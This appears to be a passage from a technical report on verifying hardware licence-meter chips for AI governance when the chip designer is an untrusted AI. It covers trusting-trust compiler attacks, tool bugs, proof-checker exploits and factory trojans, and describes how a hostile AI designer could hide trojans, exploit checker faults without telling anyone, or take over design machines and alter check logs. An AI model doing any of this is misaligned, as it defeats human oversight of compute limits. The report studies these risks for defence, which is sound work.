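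No finished guarantee processor exists to compare with the verified cores, but its task would be very different. Parfait's chips communicate over a four-wire serial link, whereas a guarantee processor would have to read the traffic of an accelerator that can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second with its neighbours. Parfait is also limited to simple processors, and its developers expect that fast ones, which execute instructions out of order, will need new techniques. The two-copy checks work on such processors, but they cover narrower properties and leave out large parts of the design. With the methods of 2024, it therefore looks feasible to verify a core that holds the key, checks licences and signs reports, but not one that also does all the measuring.

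AI has probably moved this limit. The AI agents that verified xv6 down to its processor in 2026 wrote 1.6 million lines of proof, compared with fewer than a thousand for any chip in the table. The comparison is loose, because Knox and Parfait leave most of the work to solvers, and a proof that a system behaves correctly doesn't show that its timing leaks no secrets. However, nearly everything a person had to write for Parfait's hardware proofs was an emulator, a hint for the solver or a map between registers. Unless an emulator computes too much, mistakes in these can only make the proof fail, so an untrusted AI can write them. There is still no published evidence that AI can do so for a chip with fast traffic.

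### What a digital model leaves out

All these proofs describe a chip as zeros and ones that change at clock ticks. A real chip also draws power, emits radio waves and gets warm, and each of these depends a little on the data it is processing. Athalye and colleagues exclude all three from Parfait's guarantee.

A designer could exploit this by adding registers that only switch on and off in a pattern set by the key. No output changes, so the circuit still refines its reference machine and satisfies noninterference, but someone who measures the chip's power draw can read the key. Rejecting any register that never affects an output stops the crudest version of this attack. Duque Antón and colleagues go further for the circuits their method covers, because a trojan that leaks through the power supply still has to appear somewhere in the RTL. Neither check stops a designer from arranging useful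 registers so that their switching reveals more than it needs to. Circuits designed honestly also leak this way, and engineers reduce the leak by splitting each secret into random pieces so that no single wire depends on the whole secret.

The proofs also assume that every gate works. A laser or a dip in the supply voltage can flip a register, so someone could use either to trigger the licence meter trojan that reacts only to counter values above 1,000. That trojan passes a refinement proof too, because *R* never has to pair those states with anything. People can add specific faults to the model and, for instance, require the accelerator to stop within one tick of any single flipped bit. That covers only the faults they list, and the owner of a data centre could have years to try others on the chip.

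## Compromised design tools and Thompson's trusting-trust attack

A proof about RTL applies to the chip only if the design tools translate that RTL into gates correctly. The proof checker's kernel also depends on translation, because people audit its source code but the computer runs a compiled executable. A compromised design tool could change the gates, and a compromised compiler could change the executable, without altering the RTL or source code that people read.

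### A compiler that reinfects itself

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can carry a trojan that appears nowhere in its source code. He built up the attack in three stages.

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra text it contains.
2. A compiler written in its own language can pass on facts that its source no longer states. To teach the C compiler a new code for the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. After that, the programmer can replace the 11 with the new code, since the new executable already translates that code into 11. The number has vanished from the source, but every later executable inherits it.
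3. Thompson added two trojans to the compiler. One recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password of Thompson's choosing. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so the other trojan recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both trojans into the new executable. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the trojans from the source. From then on, the infected executable turned clean source into another infected executable.

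Thompson tried the attack on colleagues but never released it. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who developed a defence against it, describes what happened on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. A mistake by Thompson made the infected compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. His colleagues noticed the growth and tinkered until the self-copying part broke, but Thompson was never sure they understood what they had found.

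Simpler attacks on programming tools have done real damage. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Xcode, the program used to write iPhone apps, put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

Thompson warned that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode as well as a compiler, and that trojans are harder to detect at lower levels. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) supports his warning with an attack that spreads through the build of the Linux distribution NixOS. The attack uses strip, a small utility that trims finished programs and never reads source code, so an audit of the compilers alone would have missed it.

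### Two targets

A compiler infected to help the untrusted designer could recognise the kernel's source and add a branch to the compiled kernel that accepts any file containing a certain long number. The kernel would pass every test, since no test file contains the number, and the designer would include the number in its proof. The designer may not have planted the trojan itself. The company or government behind it could have done so, or another AI could have while maintaining the compiler.

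This attack can be detected because it changes the kernel's verdict on the very file that people are checking. If one government builds the kernel with a clean compiler, its copy rejects the file while the infected copy accepts it. Executables from two compilers differ in most of their bytes, but they must agree on whether a proof is valid. Con-ron, the Rust translation of con-leche, offers a similar safeguard. However, different compilers can share an infected part. Clang, a common C++ compiler, and the standard Rust compiler both generate machine code with a library called LLVM, so a trojan there could reach kernels in both languages.

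The other target is the synthesis tool, the program that turns RTL into a netlist. An infected one could recognise the licence meter's counter and give it a secret refill input. The RTL would be unchanged and its proof would still be valid. A synthesis tool doesn't translate its own source code, so it can't reinfect itself as Thompson's compiler did, but an infected compiler could reinfect it at every build. An attacker wouldn't need this trick with a commercial tool, because outsiders can't read its source.

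### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's defence uses an unrelated compiler to test a suspect one. Let c(*s*, *e*) be the executable that results from running compiler *e* on source *s*. Suppose *A* is the suspect executable, *s* is its published source, and *T* is a compiler from somewhere else that can translate *s*. The test has two compilations and a comparison:

*B* = c(*s*, *T*)

*D* = c(*s*, *B*)

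Is *D* identical to *A*, bit for bit?

*B* and *A* will not be identical, because *T* makes its own choices of machine instructions. But if *A* is honest, both are faithful translations of *s*, so they behave alike and must produce the same output from the same input. Feeding *s* to each gives c(*s*, *A*) = c(*s*, *B*). Since *A* supposedly came from compiling *s* with itself, the left side is *A*, and the right side is *D*. If *A* contains Thompson's trojans and *T* doesn't, *D* is clean and the comparison fails. (If an older version of the compiler produced *A*, the first step compiles the older version's source instead.)

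The conclusion depends on several conditions:

- *T*, the computer and the program that compares the files contain nothing that would falsify this particular test. They may contain other trojans.
- *T* supports every language feature that *s* uses and translates it correctly.
- The compiler that *s* describes is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. *T* needn't be.
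- People have the exact source, settings and libraries behind *A*. Many software makers don't record enough to rebuild their own executables.

Wheeler proved formally that the test works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC (a large C compiler used in industry) and a deliberately infected Lisp compiler. The defender can choose *T* after the attacker has finished. A government could write its own *T* and keep it secret, which would give it the same advantage as a secret kernel.

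Diversity among compilers and systems is easy to overstate, though. The developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler, rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got identical executables each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it raised confidence only to a limited extent, because the three systems shared a compiler family and many other components.

A passed test also shows only that the executable matches the source. A trojan written openly in the source would still pass, so somebody has to read the source.

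### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another defence is to build a compiler without relying on an existing one. Programmers start with an executable so small that a person can check every byte, use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source, and repeat the process until they have a modern compiler.

The usual starting point is hex0, a program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that more than 22,000 software packages could be traced back to a 357-byte version of it. StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes a seed of 181 bytes, or 362 hexadecimal digits. The Guix manual explains that hex0's source code is the executable's bytes written in hexadecimal, with comments added. A reader can therefore produce the executable without any translation program by deleting the comments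 and converting the digits by hand.

StageX starts from hex0 and builds simple assemblers, then a minimal C compiler, then an early GCC. It then builds several later versions of GCC in turn, because an early GCC cannot build a recent one directly. At least two maintainers build each package separately, on processors from different manufacturers, and compare the results. The comparison alone would not reveal an infected compiler that all the maintainers used, so the chain's protection depends on never bringing in a ready-made compiler.

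People who build software from a 181-byte seed still have to trust much more than those 181 bytes. In 2023 Guix still needed a ready-made 25-megabyte program, about 73,000 times the size of its seed, to direct the first builds, which ran on an existing Linux kernel. Newer projects try to remove the operating system too, by booting a computer straight from a small seed. According to Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), one programmer had the first stages working that way on several kinds of processor by April. The chain also contains the source code of hundreds of packages, which somebody ought to read. The task is smaller for a proof checker, because the chain can stop at the first compiler that can build it.

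### When the compiler's source is wrong

Neither double-compiling nor a clean seed protects against an accidental bug in a compiler, because every faithful build reproduces the bug. The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 shows what such a bug can do when a proof relies on compiled code.

Lean has a low-level function that extracts part of a string. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. Ilunga applied the function to a string containing the words "a truly marvelous proof". He used Lean's ordinary evaluator to prove that the extracted part was empty, and the native_decide command, which trusts compiled code, to prove that the same part contained those words. Together, the results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one.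 Fermat's Last Theorem followed immediately from that contradiction, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines.

The kernel worked correctly, because the file had added the compiler's answer to its axioms. Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included the extra one, so a procedure that accepted only the three standard axioms would have rejected the file. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault had been in every stable version up to 4.33.1 and was found during a trial of AI code review with GPT-5.6. An AI designer could search for similar faults without telling anyone.

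Banning native_decide would keep out proofs that rely on it to run compiled code, but the kernel is itself a compiled program, so its results still depend on the compiler that built it.

### Candle: a proof checker verified down to machine code

CakeML, a compiler for an ML-family language, goes further than a clean build. It has a proof in HOL4 that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program requires, except that a program may stop early if it runs out of memory. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developers compile a program by evaluating the compiler inside the prover, which produces machine code together with a theorem about it. They compile CakeML itself in the same way, so no older CakeML executable can infect the new one.

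Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its correctness theorem covers the machine code and guarantees that every theorem the program outputs is valid in higher-order logic. This also removes much of the objection to running a hostile author's HOL Light proof. The guarantee holds whatever program the author supplies, because CakeML, unlike OCaml, offers no way around its type system, and Candle's correctness proof takes the user's code into account.

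Candle still depends on HOL4 and the ML compiler that built it. An attacker who infected that compiler could make HOL4 accept a false theorem about Candle, but would have had to prepare such a trojan before the developers finished the proof. Rechecking the proof with a copy of HOL4 built by another compiler can reduce this risk. The guarantee also assumes that the operating system loads the program correctly and that the processor follows the prover's model of its instruction set.

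### Faults in hardware design tools

Chip designers have no counterpart to CakeML in everyday use, and the tools they do use make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) tested five synthesis tools on random Verilog designs for 18,000 hours of processor time. After each run, a solver checked whether the netlist behaved exactly like the design. They reported seven cases in which a tool silently produced the wrong circuit, four in the open-source Yosys and three in the commercial Vivado, and found none in Intel's Quartus Prime. In one case, Vivado widened a negative number incorrectly, so a comparison in the netlist matched a different input than it did in the source.

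Newer tools have such faults too. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, reported 15 bugs in five months, and the tools' makers confirmed nine of them as new.

After synthesis, another program places the gates and routes the wires between them. Engineers have finished most of their checks by then, and the program's output is very hard to read. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, gave AMD's Vivado tool 57,316 random netlists. About 3.3% behaved differently afterwards, and the team traced failures to two bugs in Vivado's optimisations at this stage. AMD confirmed and fixed one of them. Vivado held certificates under two international safety standards at the time.

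These experiments mostly concern FPGA tools, whereas manufacturers would probably make a governance chip with fixed circuitry and other tools. They still show that a hostile designer may not have to compromise any tool. It can search for a case that a public or commercial tool translates wrongly, then write the RTL around that case. The RTL would obey the rule and have a valid proof, but the netlist would break the rule. For example, if the tool mistranslated a comparison in the licence meter, the accelerator could stay on when the counter reaches zero.

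The designer could also use its file to attack the computer that processes it. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes design files that exploit a bug in a design tool to run an attacker's code on the machine. An AI that gained control this way could alter the netlist or the log of which checks succeeded. People should therefore run the design tools on isolated computers and check the results elsewhere.

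A deliberately compromised tool could easily insert a trojan in the netlist. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a program that reads a large netlist, finds signals that rarely change and adds a trigger and a payload there. The program is meant to test trojan detectors, and the leading detectors based on machine learning missed its insertions. It only imitates trojans and doesn't change the chip's visible functions, but a malicious synthesis tool could follow the same steps with a harmful payload. *TPAD* (2015) treated synthesis tools, layout tools and factories as untrusted, and proposed changes to a chip's design that would prevent the tools from inserting trojans. It still required trusted RTL, which an untrusted designer doesn't provide.

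### Taking the synthesis tool out of the trusted base

Nobody has to trust the synthesis tool if the final theorem is about the netlist. The designer can prove that theorem directly. In the early 1990s, an American project verified a processor called FM9001 this way, using a language for describing netlists, and LSI Logic manufactured it.

A direct proof is harder to find because a netlist represents numbers and counters only as individual bits. It is usually easier to prove the rule for the RTL and then prove that this particular netlist behaves like the RTL. This second step, called translation validation, examines one output of the tool instead of the tool's code, so it works even if the tool is secret or malicious.

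For the licence meter, the comparison begins by matching each register in the RTL with one in the netlist. A solver then searches for current register values and inputs that would give the two versions a different next value for any register or a different value for any output. The signal that enables the accelerator depends only on ten counter bits and whether a licence has arrived, so there are 2^11, or 2,048, cases to compare. If both versions start in the same state and the solver finds no difference, they agree at every later tick by induction. The solver can supply an LRAT certificate, so people don't have to trust the solver either.

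This check prevents the tool from hiding a trojan in states that the chip never reaches, because the solver compares those states too. The tool could still exploit a don't-care, as Fern's trojans did, unless every X has a fixed value. The comparison is harder if the tool has moved or merged registers, as optimising tools often do, because the designer then has to supply an invariant that relates the original registers to the new ones.

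An equivalence check can share a fault with the tool it checks. Herklotz and Wickerson used Yosys to prepare designs for their solver, and point out that a bug in Yosys could therefore affect both sides of a comparison and go unnoticed.

A subtler problem arises when programs interpret Verilog differently. *Lutsig* (Lööw, 2021) gives an example with two kinds of assignment, one that takes effect at once and one that waits until the end of the clock tick. A block sets *b* to 0 at the end of the tick if *a* is 1, and then sets *b* to 1 at once. If *a* is 0, *b* should end up as 1, but a natural way of translating the code into gates gives 0. At the time, Yosys silently mistranslated some designs that mix the two kinds. If the prover follows one reading and both the synthesis tool and the equivalence checker follow another, every check passes even though the chip is wrong.

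Lööw's remedy is to do all the steps in one theorem prover. Lutsig is a Verilog compiler with a HOL4 proof that its netlists behave like the source. Combining this proof with a proof about the Verilog design gives a theorem about the netlist alone. The definition of Verilog then no longer has to be trusted, because an error in it can prevent the proofs from being combined but can't make the final theorem false. Lutsig rejects designs that mix blocking and nonblocking assignments to the same variable.

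Lutsig's last step maps small groups of gates onto the lookup tables of an FPGA. Lööw expected a good optimiser to be too slow to run inside the prover, so an unverified program proposes the mapping. A SAT solver then compares each lookup table with the gates it replaces, and HOL4 reconstructs the solver's proof. The same arrangement would let an untrusted AI supply the entire synthesis tool, since a bad netlist would fail the check.

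The drawback is that Lutsig produces less efficient circuits. For a small filter, it needed 32 lookup tables and Vivado needed 29, but Lööw concedes that on larger designs Lutsig "stands no chance" against mature tools. A government might accept a larger circuit for the small core that holds the key and the counter, and use translation validation for the rest.

### What a theorem about gates still assumes

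A netlist theorem leaves these things in the trusted base:

- **The model of the gate library.** The factory supplies a library of ready-made gates, and the theorem relies on a description of what each one does. A four-input gate has only 16 cases to check against its circuit diagram, but a memory block is much harder.
- **Timing.** The proof assumes that every signal settles before the next clock tick. A separate program calculates whether it will.
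- **File formats.** Some program has to write the proven netlist to a file that other tools can read. Lutsig's was unverified.
- **Later changes.** Placement and routing can still alter the logic. Engineers also add circuitry for distributing the clock and for testing the finished chip, and the test circuitry often lets a tester read or set any register. On a governance chip, that would expose the key and the counter.

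The natural way to address the last item is to extract the netlist again after placement and routing and repeat the comparison. Cosgrove and colleagues did a version of this. They first checked whether the two netlists had the same structure, then used a SAT solver to search for a difference, and if the solver ran out of time, they simulated 100,000 random inputs. The simulation is reasonable for finding accidental bugs, but it would miss a trojan with a long trigger. For a governance chip, people would have to wait for the solver to finish or divide the problem into smaller parts. The comparison also covers only the logic, so it can't detect whether the tool has accidentally joined two wires in the layout.

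Letting the designer supply the netlist makes this final comparison more important, because a hostile designer could supply one that ordinary synthesis tools never produce. Toolmakers have tested placement and routing much less on such netlists, which is why Cosgrove and colleagues generated them.

### The checker runs on a chip too

A kernel checks all these proofs, and it runs on a processor that somebody designed with similar tools. A trojan in that processor could recognise the AI designer's proof file and report that the kernel had accepted it. Even if the processor has been verified, the computer that checked that verification could be compromised in the same way.

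Silver, the verified processor from Lööw's thesis, shows how far proof can reduce the problem. Lööw and colleagues ran CakeML programs on it, including a sorting program, the CakeML compiler and a checker for HOL proofs stored in the OpenTheory format. For each program, they could combine three results: the program meets its specification, the compiler translates it correctly into Silver's machine code, and the Verilog circuit executes that code correctly. The programs run without an operating system, so the combined theorem doesn't have to cover one. It guarantees that if the program and its input are in memory at the start, the processor eventually halts, having written the correct output or, if memory ran out, the beginning of it.

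Building the whole stack also exposed a mistake in the earlier work: two of the CakeML theorem's assumptions about the computer's initial state contradicted each other. The team discovered this only when it tried to prove that Silver satisfied them. The impossible reset assumptions in the licence meter's specification are the same kind of fault, and here it occurred in the main theorem of one of the most carefully verified compilers.

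Silver's theorem covers the processor only down to its Verilog. The team used Vivado to turn the Verilog into a working processor and assumed that Vivado had no bugs. A year later, Herklotz and Wickerson reported three mistranslations by Vivado. A commercial ARM processor running Linux loaded Silver's memory and handled its output. The team chose this setup for convenience and suggested simpler replacements. Lutsig could now cover part of the path from the Verilog to the hardware, but the FPGA would still be a complex commercial chip.

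Speed is a practical obstacle. Compiling a one-line program took two to three seconds on an Intel processor and about four hours on Silver, making Silver roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times slower. At that rate, a proof that takes a minute to check on an ordinary computer would take about four days on Silver, and one that takes an hour would take most of a year. Silver's setup also limits the input to about 5 megabytes, and the consistency proof for con-leche is more than 100 times that size.

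Another reply is to use old computers. A processor from 2005 can't contain a trojan that an AI designed in 2026, and it is fast enough to check most proofs overnight. It may still contain a backdoor that people put there. It also has accidental faults, many of them documented, which an AI designer could try to exploit. The disk and the firmware have to be as old as the processor. Governments would also need to find machines with a known history, because the date on a sealed box doesn't prove what is inside.

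Using several different machines is easier. Two governments could check the proof on processors from different manufacturers, with different instruction sets, bought from shops chosen at random. An attacker would have to compromise all of them, because a single different result would reveal the attack. However, a few companies supply the design tools for most commercial processors, so one infected tool could affect otherwise unrelated chips. Adding an old machine helps, since its processor was designed with earlier versions of the tools.

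People can also interfere with the trigger. A trojan in a processor has to detect the right moment from instructions and data alone. Before each run, the governments could rename every definition in the proof file, shuffle the lines whose order doesn't matter and rebuild the kernel with small random changes. The proof would stay valid, but a trigger that relies on a secret number or an exact sequence of instructions would stop working. A trigger based on the general shape of the proof might still work.

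Wheeler considered applying double-compiling to hardware and found that the main technical difficulty was comparing the results. It is easy to check whether two files are identical, but there is no equally simple test for two pieces of silicon. Chip designers may also have no legal right to see the contents of circuit blocks they license from other companies.

The remaining option is to make the checker simple enough to run on a processor that people can inspect. According to Guix's logs, somebody has already built hex0 directly in hardware, with buttons for entering a program and jumping to it. A checker for LRAT certificates or Metamath proofs needs more hardware than that, but it doesn't need a modern processor, because the designer's fast computers have already done the work of finding the proof.

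At a million clock ticks a second and 100 ticks for each byte of the proof, such a machine would get through a one-gigabyte file in about 28 hours. Engineers could build the processor from simple logic chips with a few gates each, bought from many suppliers, and measure the signals between them. The machine would need a large memory, which would have to be a modern chip, but the processor could store a checksum with every entry and halt if one didn't match. To get past ordinary checksums, a malicious memory chip would have to identify which wrong entries helped the designer and forge their checksums too. A secret key in the checksum calculation would make that much harder, but would add a few gates for people to inspect.

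## From checked netlist to manufactured chip

The theorem describes a netlist, but the rule depends on the manufactured chip, and no proof can show that the two match. The acceptance procedure has so far relied on the assumption that the AI designer cannot touch the chip in the factory. That assumption is not enough, because a company or government that wants to get around the limit may own the factory, employ someone there or intercept a shipment. The designer can also help such an accomplice through the files it supplies. In a layout, for example, it can leave an empty patch beside the wire that enables the accelerator, where the accomplice can add circuitry.

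### What can change after the netlist

| Step | What happens | What someone could change |
|---|---|---|
| Placement and routing | Software gives every gate a position and draws the wires as shapes in a layout file | Leave useful gaps, or run two wires so close together that one disturbs the other |
| Handover | The design team sends the layout file to the factory | Swap one gate for another of the same size |
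| Masks | A mask maker turns the layout into stencils for light | Alter a single stencil |
| Wafer | The factory builds up the transistors and wires, layer by layer | Weaken chosen transistors, or make them age early |
| Packaging and transport | Other companies seal, test and ship the chips | Substitute a counterfeit |

A hash protects the layout file only until the factory starts using it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the file can swap gates while everyone else in the factory follows the normal routine.

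Counterfeit chips are already a practical problem. In 2010, US prosecutors charged a chip broker, VisionTech, with selling fakes, many of them meant for uses such as train brakes and the radar systems of fighter jets.

### Transistors with the wrong doping

Factories dope silicon with traces of other elements, which determine whether a region carries current by positive or negative charges. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extended from a 2013 paper) showed that the wrong type of doping in parts of a gate can hold its output at one value. For example, an inverter, which should output the opposite of its input, can be made to always output 1. The wires and the shapes of the transistors stay the same.

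A gate-level model cannot show this change, because it records only that there is an inverter at a certain place.

A crude trojan in the licence meter could hold the enabling signal at 1, but the first test without a licence would expose it. Becker and colleagues chose a target that is much harder to test, a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces 128-bit numbers, but their trojan fixes part of its internal state, so an attacker who knows the fixed values has only 2^*n* possibilities to try, where the attacker chooses *n* in advance. The generator still passes its built-in self-test and the standard statistical tests for randomness.

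If a governance chip made its signing key with such a generator and *n* were 32, the attacker would have about 4.3 billion possible keys to try, few enough for an ordinary computer. Governments could prevent this by each contributing secret random bits to the key when they set up the chip.

Becker and colleagues expected their trojans to escape optical inspection. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, then showed on a test chip that an electron microscope or an ion beam can reveal the doping type. Dorschel and colleagues expect examining a whole chip this way to be extremely expensive.

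### A trigger made of electric charge

A dopant trojan can only alter existing gates, so it is hard to give one an elaborate trigger. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) instead added one small component built around a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, then leaks away between switches. In ordinary use the capacitor stays nearly empty. If a program makes the wire switch rapidly, the charge builds past a threshold and forces one register bit to a chosen value. In their processor, this bit determined whether a program had full control of the machine.

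The team had the processor manufactured, then tested ten copies at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. The attack worked on all ten, and five ordinary programs never set it off. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip. A digital counter for the same job needed 91 cells (the ready-made gates from which engineers assemble a chip), whereas this attack needs as few as one. In simulation, the trojan drew at most half a microwatt, while the processor drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts, so measuring the chip's power would not reveal it.

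In the licence meter, the forced bit could be the highest bit of the counter. An owner who knew the trigger would gain 512 ticks without a licence each time they used it. The sum of *used* and the counter could then exceed 1,000 in the silicon, although the proof that it never does would still be correct for the netlist.

A gate-level model has only zeros and ones, so it cannot represent a half-charged capacitor. The extra component is also missing from the netlist, because the attacker adds it to the finished layout. *When Capacitors Attack* proposes formal methods for detecting such trojans. However, a formal method can only examine a description of the chip, and the factory can add the component after people have checked every description.

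The attacker needs a gap in the layout, so engineers can try to leave none. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

### Comparing the silicon with the layout

The most direct defence is to photograph a finished chip and compare it with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Engineers name each generation by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, smaller transistors.

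The team member who had designed the chips could not alter the finished silicon, so he made ten small changes to each layout file. The others had to find the differences without being told where they were. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the file.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
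|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. A person could look at each of those alarms, unlike the alarms from the netlist detectors that flag half a chip. The three changes they missed were swaps of one working cell for another on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) notes that at 28 nm a single hair can hide a whole row of cells, and the team hoped a clean room and a better microscope would help.

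Dorschel and colleagues used the same photographs to test whether better images would be enough. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their method missed none of the original changes. But on the 28 nm chip they found five pairs of cells with different functions but the same via pattern. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had some pairs that nearly matched. Most of the lookalikes are opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

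To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, they swapped two cells in a 28 nm layout of the Ibex processor, which gave every program full privileges without moving any wires. They did not manufacture this version. An ordinary test would expose the change as soon as a program tried something forbidden, and hiding it behind a trigger would take more swaps.

The remedy is to leave out the lookalike cells when turning the RTL into gates. Dorschel and colleagues found that this adds almost nothing to the size of the circuit. For a governance chip, people should publish the list of permitted cells along with the specification. Otherwise, an untrusted designer could arrange the circuit so that a single invisible swap in the factory lifts the limit.

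Current AI accelerators have much smaller features than these chips. ASM International, a society of materials engineers, has published an estimate that photographing one layer of a 14 nm chip takes a little over 29 days, at 2 microseconds per one-nanometre pixel. At that rate, a square millimetre takes about 23 days, and one layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take one microscope about 50 years. Removing the layers cleanly is also difficult at this scale. According to ASM International (2025), some structures on a 10 nm chip wore away at a different rate from their surroundings and left material behind.

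Machine learning can help read noisy pictures. *DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) detected altered shapes with over 91% accuracy, but on a chip with millions of shapes, the remaining errors could leave a very large number for people to check.

### How many chips to destroy

Imaging a chip at this level of detail destroys it, so the chips inspected are never the ones in use. X-rays can leave a chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that existing X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail. Inspectors therefore have to examine a random sample.

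Suppose a share *f* of the chips in a large batch contain a trojan, and inspectors pick *n* chips at random. The chance that they pick only trojan-free chips is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of picking at least one chip with a trojan, they need (1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

| Share with the trojan | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
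| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 36 hours of imaging per chip, a sample of 299 would keep one microscope busy for about 15 months.

The right row depends on how many altered chips the cheat needs. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, so someone who wants to exceed a limit on training has to alter thousands of governance chips. If 5,000 of 100,000 chips contain the trojan, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including one. If ten altered chips were enough for the cheat, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 chips for the same chance. Designers should therefore make sure that no single chip can authenticate many others. For example, each chip needs its own signing key, so that a stolen key exposes only one accelerator.

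A trojan on a mask normally appears in every chip, so sampling one chip is enough. But a mask can carry many copies of a small chip, and an attacker could alter only one of them. With 50 copies per mask, 2% of the chips would contain the trojan, and a random sample would need 149 chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognise each one only half the time, independently for each chip, a 1% share of bad chips counts as 0.5% and the required sample rises from 299 to 598. If the trojan consists of lookalike cells, inspectors miss it every time and a bigger sample doesn't help. The factory also must not know which chips will be inspected, so inspectors should choose them after delivery and occasionally take chips from working machines.

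### An untrusted chip that proves each result

Few governments have an advanced chip factory of their own, and in 2016 only five countries had one. A government could make the whole chip in an older factory that it trusts, but the chip would be far slower. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) explores a compromise in which a fast chip from an untrusted factory does the work and sends a proof of each result to a slower chip from a trusted factory, which checks it. (An ASIC is a chip made for one purpose.) Each proof covers a single computation that has just taken place, unlike the designer's proof, which covers everything the circuit could ever do.

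Their system, Zebra, handles computations made of layers of additions and multiplications modulo a prime. The fast chip returns the output, and the slow chip then queries it about one layer at a time, working back to the input. The values in each layer define a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so if the output is wrong, a query at a random point almost always leads to a false claim about the layer before. The slow chip already has the input, so it can check the last claim itself.

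For 20 layers of 16,384 operations and the prime 2^61 − 1, a wrong output has less than a 1 in 10^15 chance of passing. This bound holds however much computing power the other side has, which is useful against an AI that may know algorithms nobody else does. But the random questions come from an encrypted hard drive, so the encryption must also be secure.

The table gives the resources needed for one standard calculation, the number theoretic transform, with a trusted 350 nm chip and an untrusted 7 nm chip. Wahby and colleagues derived the figures from circuit synthesis, simulation and published measurements, without manufacturing the chips.

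| Numbers in the transform | Energy, trusted chip | Energy, untrusted chip | One result every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.38 mJ | 0.0007 mJ | 3.1 µs |
| 1,024 | 2.7 mJ | 0.016 mJ | 20 µs |
| 8,192 | 17 mJ | 0.22 mJ | 133 µs |

In Zebra, the trusted chip only checks the fast chip's work, but it uses about 99% of the energy. Doing the whole calculation on a trusted chip takes less energy than Zebra for a transform of 64 numbers and about the same for 1,024. On larger transforms, Zebra is two to three times more energy-efficient. Zebra needs a gap of more than ten years between the technologies of the two chips' factories, and even then it uses orders of magnitude more energy than running the fast chip unchecked.

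Zebra's accounting also leaves out the work of preparing the questions. At 10,000 runs a second, it would use up a 10-terabyte drive of them every day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) calls this assumption "preposterous" and presents a successor, Giraffe, whose accounting includes the preparation. Giraffe breaks even when about 30 copies of the same computation run in parallel.

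This would be pointless for the licence meter, since a trusted chip can subtract one from a counter with less computation than it needs to check a proof that another chip did so. It is also poorly suited to hashing network traffic, because hash functions work on individual bits, and imitating bit operations with arithmetic modulo a prime takes many operations.

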